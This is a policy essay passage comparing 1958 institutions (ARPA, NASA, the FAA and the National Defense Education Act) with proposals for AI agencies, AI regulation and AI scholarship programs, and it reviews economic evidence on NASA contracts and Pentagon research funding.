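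### What ARPA became

ARPA had been the national space agency for about eight months when NASA opened. After losing its space projects, ARPA kept some work on missile defense, nuclear test detection and new materials, but it had to find another purpose. It became the Pentagon's funder of research that was too risky or too long-term for the armed services. In 1962 it hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run a computing program. The office he founded later funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and much of early American AI research.

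DARPA, as it is now called, has only about 220 government employees and no laboratories of its own. Nearly half are program managers, who usually come from universities or companies and leave after three to five years. A manager proposes a technical goal and must explain what is new about the approach, who would benefit, what it would cost and how to test progress. If the director approves, the manager pays competing teams at companies and universities to attempt it. Managers can drop teams that miss their targets, and the agency can end a whole program without closing a laboratory or laying off permanent staff.

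An agency that can easily stop work will sometimes stop too early. In 1976 ARPA ended a five-year program on speech recognition, even though one of the program's systems could handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and had met most of the goals. ARPA returned to the subject in the 1980s. Researchers who depend on such an agency need other sources of money.

The Space Act let NASA enter into "other transactions", which are agreements outside the usual contracting rules, and Congress extended a similar power to DARPA in 1989. These agreements make it easier to work with companies that don't normally sell to the government. This power may be more useful to an AI agency than DARPA's name.

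### AI proposals and the models they borrow

In 2018 the *American Prospect*, a liberal magazine, published a proposal for a civilian digital agency modeled on NASA. Several later proposals are closer to ARPA. In November 2019 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, proposed a technology fund that would spend $100 billion over five years on AI and other fields. He and his allies turned this into a bill to give the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, a technology branch with managers like DARPA's. Congress passed a smaller version in 2022.

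The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it, went further in 2021 and recommended a separate National Technology Foundation. It would have worked alongside the NSF and turned research into usable technology. The commission feared that an agency built for basic science would not take enough engineering risks. The argument against a new agency was much the same as the Budget Bureau's in 1958, that building on an existing one is quicker. Congress chose to expand the NSF.

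Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which opened in January 2023, is a closer copy of ARPA. Its programme directors serve fixed terms and pay outside teams to do the work. One programme has looked for mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems. Parliament protected ARIA from closure for ten years and exempted it from freedom of information law. But a House of Commons committee complained in 2021 that the planned agency was "a brand in search of a product", and ARIA has no equivalent of the Pentagon, which has problems it wants solved and a large budget for buying the results.

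Other writers disagree about which crash program to copy. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. An article in *Lawfare*, a publication on national security law, argued for a program like Apollo instead. The Army built the atomic bomb in secret, while NASA went to the moon in public, with a goal and a deadline that anyone could check. Apollo is the better model if the aim is to keep public support and work with allies. But "lead the world in AI" is a vaguer goal than landing on the moon, because nobody could say when the program had achieved it.

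In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, argues that political leaders chose to make space peaceful, even during the Cold War, and could do the same with AI. One of her main examples is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim territory on the moon. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree on limits, but weaker evidence that they can make a technology peaceful. It did not restrict spy satellites or ICBMs, and the governments that signed it controlled nearly all the rockets.

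The Genesis Mission is modeled on the Manhattan Project, at least in its rhetoric. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The energy secretary runs it, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform that its national laboratories and outside partners can use. By the end of 2025, the department had signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

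Genesis does not separate civilian from military work as the Space Act did. The Energy Department does open research on subjects such as fusion and designs nuclear warheads. It inherited much of this work from the Atomic Energy Commission, which Killian and his colleagues had rejected as a home for the space program. The energy secretary must make sure that the platform meets classification and other security rules, but the order does not settle in advance which projects are civilian, as section 102 of the Space Act did.

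### How well the precedents fit AI

NASA is a poor model for the regulators proposed in the main AI bills now in Congress, because it built and flew spacecraft and did not regulate companies. In 1958 there was no private space industry to regulate. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals. None of the three is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

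A closer precedent is the Federal Aviation Agency, created the same summer to manage air traffic and set safety rules. Eisenhower signed the law creating it on 23 August 1958, after a series of midair collisions. NASA kept doing research on aircraft, and the new agency regulated the people who flew them. When private companies began to launch rockets in the 1980s, Congress made the Transportation Department, not NASA, responsible for licensing them.

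There is good reason to separate promoting a technology from regulating it. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power, and critics accused it of regulating too leniently. Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The Commerce Department is already responsible for promoting American AI exports, so an AI regulator there would need some independence from the rest of the department.

A larger difference is that the government employed von Braun's team and owned its rockets, which let Eisenhower move the team from the Army to NASA. Private companies built the leading AI models and employ the people who understand them. A president can't transfer a team from OpenAI to a federal agency by executive order. An AI agency could buy access to models, pay for computing power or compete to hire its own researchers. In 1958 Congress let NASA hire up to 260 people outside the normal civil service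 rules, at salaries of up to $21,000. Salaries under a similar exemption today would fall far short of what the leading AI companies pay.

The rule dividing civilian from military work is also harder to apply to AI. A satellite usually had a main purpose by the time it was built, even if its rocket did not, but a general AI model may not have one. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and all four companies also sell their models to the public. Whether such a model was "primarily associated" with defense would depend on the customer.

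A version of section 102 for AI would therefore have to divide the work between agencies by task instead of by model. Testing whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, so that work belongs with the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. A civilian agency could openly test whether the same model gives dangerous medical advice and publish the results, since that work doesn't require classified knowledge.

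## Funding research and education, and checking what it bought

ARPA and NASA both needed scientists and engineers, and Congress tried to increase the supply through the National Defense Education Act (NDEA), which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958. The program was small compared with the space program. Congress planned to spend roughly $850 million on it over four years, while NASA's budget for 1966 alone was $5.9 billion.

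### What the NDEA paid for

In the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (U.S. Congress, 1958), Congress set a ceiling for most programs and then had to vote the money each year. The main ones were:

| Title | Purpose | Ceiling over four years |
|---|---|---|
| II | Student loans | $295 million, plus $25 million in loans to colleges |
| III | Equipment and supervisors for science, mathematics and language teaching in schools | $300 million |
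| IV | 5,500 graduate fellowships | no fixed sum |
| V | Testing and guidance in secondary schools | $88 million |
| VI | Modern languages | $61 million |
| VII | Research on teaching with television and film | $18 million |
| VIII | Technical training below college level | $60 million |

A student could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in total, at 3 percent interest, and had about ten years to repay after leaving college. The yearly limit nearly covered tuition at the University of Pennsylvania, which was $1,050 in 1958, according to Diverse's *Student Loans and American Skills*. Colleges ran the loan funds and added at least one dollar for every nine from the government. They had to give special consideration to good students who wanted to become schoolteachers and to students strong in science, mathematics, engineering or a modern language. For each year a borrower taught in a public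 school, the government cancelled 10 percent of the loan, up to half of it.

Congress designed the graduate fellowships to produce university teachers. A fellow received $2,000 in the first year, rising to $2,400 in the third, and the university received up to $2,500 a year toward its costs. Only new or expanded graduate programs qualified, because Congress wanted to spread graduate training around the country. It did not restrict the fellowships to science.

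States that paid half the cost could use the school equipment money to buy laboratory apparatus and language-teaching equipment, but not textbooks. Under Title V, states tested secondary students to find the most able and paid counselors to encourage them to go to college. The language money supported university centers for languages that the government or business needed and that few Americans could study. It also paid schoolteachers $75 a week to attend training courses.

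The National Defense Education Act (NDEA) did less to train weapons scientists directly than its name suggests. Much of the money went to schools and future teachers, so it would take years to affect the supply of engineers.

### Why Congress called it a defense law

Supporters of federal aid to schools had been losing in Congress for years. Many southern members feared federal money would bring pressure to desegregate. Members also disagreed about whether Catholic schools should get a share, and conservatives thought the federal government should stay out of education.

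Calling the bill a defense measure helped it pass, because nobody disputed that the federal government should pay for defense. The label also gave the sponsors a reason to keep the bill narrow. They limited the school money to subjects they could connect with defense, and paid for equipment and minor remodeling but not new buildings. Private schools could borrow but not receive grants. Section 102 barred federal officials from controlling what schools taught or whom they hired. The House passed its version 266 to 108, and the Senate passed its own 62 to 26.

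The Eisenhower administration was already working on the need for skilled people and on equal opportunity in education before Sputnik's launch in October 1957, according to *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*. The launch gave people who already wanted a federal program a much better chance of passing one.

In July 1958 the House bill, *H.R. 13247*, still offered scholarships as well as loans. Some members objected to giving students money they would not have to repay. The House removed the scholarships, the Senate cut them back, and the final law offered undergraduates only loans.

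Congress also required anyone who took a loan or fellowship to swear allegiance to the United States and sign an affidavit that they neither believed in the violent or illegal overthrow of the government nor supported any organization that taught it. Many academics objected to the affidavit because it concerned beliefs rather than conduct. Barnard, Yale and Princeton refused the loan money, and by 1962 a total of 153 institutions had protested.

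Congress dropped the affidavit that autumn, though the protests may not have been the main reason. A student with an NSF fellowship turned out to have been convicted of contempt of Congress, which made the affidavit look useless as a screen. If supporters of an AI training program justify it on national security grounds, members of Congress will probably ask for security conditions too.

### Why it is hard to say what the NDEA achieved

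*Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (National Research Council, 1977) examined the careers of people who had held the graduate fellowships. Those careers are useful evidence of where the money went, but they don't show what the fellows would have done without it. Universities chose promising applicants, many of whom would probably have earned a doctorate anyway.

The White House science office asked for a broader review in 2005. In *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (2005), Flattau, Bracken and colleagues used existing data and historical texts to study four of the law's ten titles for the Institute for Defense Analyses. They especially wanted to know whether the law had increased the number of teachers. They concluded that the four titles, while in force, contributed to "general upward trends" and helped students from a wider range of incomes attend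 and finish college.

Enrollment trends alone support little more than the conclusion that the NDEA contributed to the growth in college enrollment. American colleges had about 3.6 million students in 1960 and 7.5 million in 1970. In those years the baby boom reached college age, a larger share of young people enrolled, and Congress passed a second big student aid law in 1965. Congress had also divided the NDEA loan money among the states in proportion to their full-time students, so states with more students got more money whether or not the loans had persuaded anyone to enroll.

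A better evaluation would have needed planning in 1958. If the government had kept records of applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship, researchers could have compared their careers with those of the fellows. A new scholarship law could require such records at fairly low cost.

More recent research suggests that government support produces extra doctorates and doesn't merely pay for students who would have found other funding. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used differences in support between agencies and over time to estimate that each additional government-funded trainee adds roughly one PhD. This makes it more plausible that the NDEA fellowships worked, but the estimate is for government funding in general.

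### What NASA's contracts did for the economy

Politicians often cite the moon landing as evidence that a big public research program makes the whole economy grow. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) tested this claim for American manufacturing.

NASA was in a hurry and hired firms that were already good at the work. Those firms might have grown anyway, so Kantor and Whalley could not simply compare places that won NASA contracts with places that did not. They needed to know which industries were suited to space work before NASA chose its contractors.

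Kantor and Whalley did this using the CIA's descriptions of Soviet space technology in National Intelligence Estimates, the same kind of document as the missile forecasts. They measured how closely the scientific terms in these estimates matched those in American patents from before 1958. Soviet engineers had to solve many of the same problems as NASA, but they had no reason to pick technologies in which American firms were about to do well. Kantor and Whalley counted an industry in a county as well placed for the space race if its early patents matched the Soviet work unusually closely.

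In their 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley checked whether industries that were well placed for the space race grew faster than others after 1958. Their sample covered 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. They focused on transportation equipment and electronics, which received nearly 90 percent of the money that NASA's main contractors spent in manufacturing. Before the space race, the well-placed industries had not been growing noticeably faster than the rest.

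In *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025), an interview about the results, Kantor put their later gain at 35 to 50 percent in employment, capital and value added (the value of what a firm produces minus what it spends on materials). Other industries in the same counties did not benefit measurably, and neither did neighboring counties. The firms became larger without becoming more productive. Whalley said the effects were not much bigger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s, so a long delay doesn't seem to explain the lack of spillovers.

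Kantor and Whalley also estimated that each extra dollar of NASA contracts added about 30 cents to local output, a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for government spending.

In their 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley estimated the multiplier at 1.6 and described it as similar to that of other government spending. The published figure is the one to cite, but with some caution, because such a large revision suggests that it depends heavily on the method. They did not find local spillovers in either version, which makes that result more dependable.

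The study also covers only manufacturing and NASA's contractors, so it misses any spillovers in universities, NASA's own laboratories or service industries. Universities employed only 1.7 percent of the people working on NASA projects in 1965, though they may have produced more than their share of new knowledge. Comparing counties can also miss benefits that reached the whole country. For example, NASA's work helped speed up the development of integrated circuits, which factories anywhere could use.

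The multiplier also leaves out the value of reaching the moon. Whalley thinks people should judge a program like Apollo mainly by how much they value completing the mission. By that standard, a program to make AI systems safer could be worth its cost even if it did little for economic growth. But its supporters shouldn't cite NASA to promise that the program will pay for itself.

### What happened when the Pentagon cut university research

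*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines what happened when the Defense Department withdrew from university research in the 1970s. Between 1945 and 1970, the department had been the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. Political pressure then reduced its funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and the funding never fully recovered.

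The number of university scientists fell, as did the output of PhDs and research. Early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry, and some became more likely to patent inventions. Across the economy, though, the cuts seem to have reduced science-based innovation in the affected technologies. The American lead shrank in fields that the Pentagon had once driven. The military was also worse off, because fewer PhDs went to work for defense companies.

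Both studies can be right, because the government was buying different things in each case. NASA mostly bought spacecraft and rockets, and ten companies received nearly 70 percent of its contract money in 1965. Kantor describes the moon program as an engineering feat that combined existing ideas and sped up their development. Other companies had little use for a product such as a moon lander. The Pentagon's university money paid for research that others could build on, and for graduate students who took their skills to their next employers.

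The comparison doesn't prove that university research has a higher fiscal multiplier than NASA's contracts, because Kantor and Whalley measured manufacturing output, while Gross and colleagues looked at scientists, doctorates and patents. A cut may also do damage faster than new money can repair it, since a scientist can leave a university in a year but takes many years to train.

Evaluating an AI program too early can be misleading. In the defense technologies most exposed to the cuts, patenting that drew on science rose at first and only later began a long decline. Someone who checked after a few years might have concluded that the cuts had helped innovation.

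If the government mostly bought computing power from a few large companies for its own AI projects, NASA's contracts would be the closer precedent. If it also gave university researchers access to that computing power, or paid for their students, the Pentagon's university funding would be closer.

### AI proposals that invoke or resemble the NDEA

Calls for a new NDEA also come from outside AI policy. An older list of recommendations in the National Academies' *Science and Technology Issues in National and Homeland Security* includes a new NDEA with graduate fellowships and loan forgiveness for undergraduates.

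In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI argued in *The Final Report* (NSCAI) that the United States had to invest in every source of AI talent. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* lists a new National Defense Education Act among the commission's main recommendations, along with more teaching of AI and other technical subjects. The commission wanted $8.2 billion for the new act, according to Federal Budget IQ's *NSCAI Spending Recommendations by Agency* (2021). That is close to the 1958 act's ceiling after adjusting for inflation.

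Congress did not pass a law of that name. Slides from a National Academies presentation treat the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as another version of the NDEA because it also supported technical education. The resemblance is loose, since most of the money Congress actually provided in the act was for chip factories, which makes the act closer to NASA's contracts.

The *NSF AI Education Act of 2026*, which Senators Jerry Moran and Maria Cantwell introduced in March, resembles the NDEA, though its scholarship provisions don't mention it. The bill would require the NSF to award scholarships for studying AI, including how to use it in farming and manufacturing and how to teach it. Undergraduates could receive tuition, fees and a stipend for up to four years, and graduate students for up to three. This is more generous than the loans of 1958 and closer to the scholarships that Congress removed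 from the NDEA. But the bill doesn't set the number of scholarships, while the NDEA fixed the number of fellowships for each year.

A House bill, the *NSF AI Education Act of 2025*, is weaker because it provides only that the NSF "may support" AI scholarships and fellowships. It would amend a 2020 law on AI research. A Senate text in the Congressional Record (2024) had already included similar scholarships in July of that year. In 1958 a House committee sent the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1958) to the full House on 15 July, and Eisenhower signed it seven weeks later.

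The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the difference goes well beyond scholarships. In *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a July 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that after Sputnik the NSF's funding tripled in a year and later grew more than tenfold. After DeepSeek released R1, by contrast, President Trump proposed cutting the budget of the NSF by 56 percent and that of the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, by nearly 40 percent. Tabarrok also pointed to higher tariffs and to foreign scientists who were leaving or staying away.

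Tabarrok's comparison is partly unfair, since it sets laws that Congress passed against budgets that a president proposed. He was also writing before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, and it isn't clear that the proposed cuts had anything to do with DeepSeek. He concedes that the big technology companies now spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the whole federal government does. Company research may keep American AI models ahead, but companies have less reason to pay for research that their competitors can use, or to train people who may work elsewhere.

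A proposed cut can reduce training even if it never happens, because a university that admits a doctoral student commits itself for years. The Association of American Universities says that universities find it harder to know how many students they can support when an agency might lose more than half of its research budget. The association has an interest in saying this because it represents the universities that receive the money, but its reasoning is sound. If the full NSF cut went through, it would be nearly as deep as the Pentagon's reduction in the 1970s.

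### Training people when AI does some of the research

Scholarships take years to help a country compete with a rival. The first NDEA fellows could receive support for up to three years from 1959, so many would still have been studying when satellite photographs dispelled fears of a missile gap in 1961. They could not have done much about the emergency that Congress cited when it funded them, but the country still needed them as professors for its growing number of students.

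The delay is a bigger problem for AI. A student who took up a four-year scholarship in the autumn of 2027 would graduate in 2031. AI systems already do part of the research this student would be preparing for, and nobody knows how much of it will still need people by then. In 1958, Congress could safely assume that the country would need more physicists and mathematicians in ten years.

This uncertainty weakens the case for paying to train large numbers of AI researchers, and especially for teaching narrow skills. The Senate bill would fund fellowships in "prompt engineering", or writing instructions for AI models, a skill that may change with each new generation of models. Those fellowships would at least last only a year. For four years of funding, a broad education in mathematics, statistics and computer science seems safer.

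The case is stronger for training people who can check an AI system's work. The government needs them to test models and write rules, and it can't leave that entirely to the companies that build the models. This may take only thousands of specialists, which wouldn't require a program on the scale of the NDEA. Continuing to train researchers would also serve as insurance, because a country that stopped would need many years to replace them if AI progress slowed.

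Congress authorized most of the NDEA's programs for four years, so it had to reconsider them in 1962. An AI training law could protect the support promised to students already enrolled, but require a review every year or two of how many new students to fund and in which subjects.
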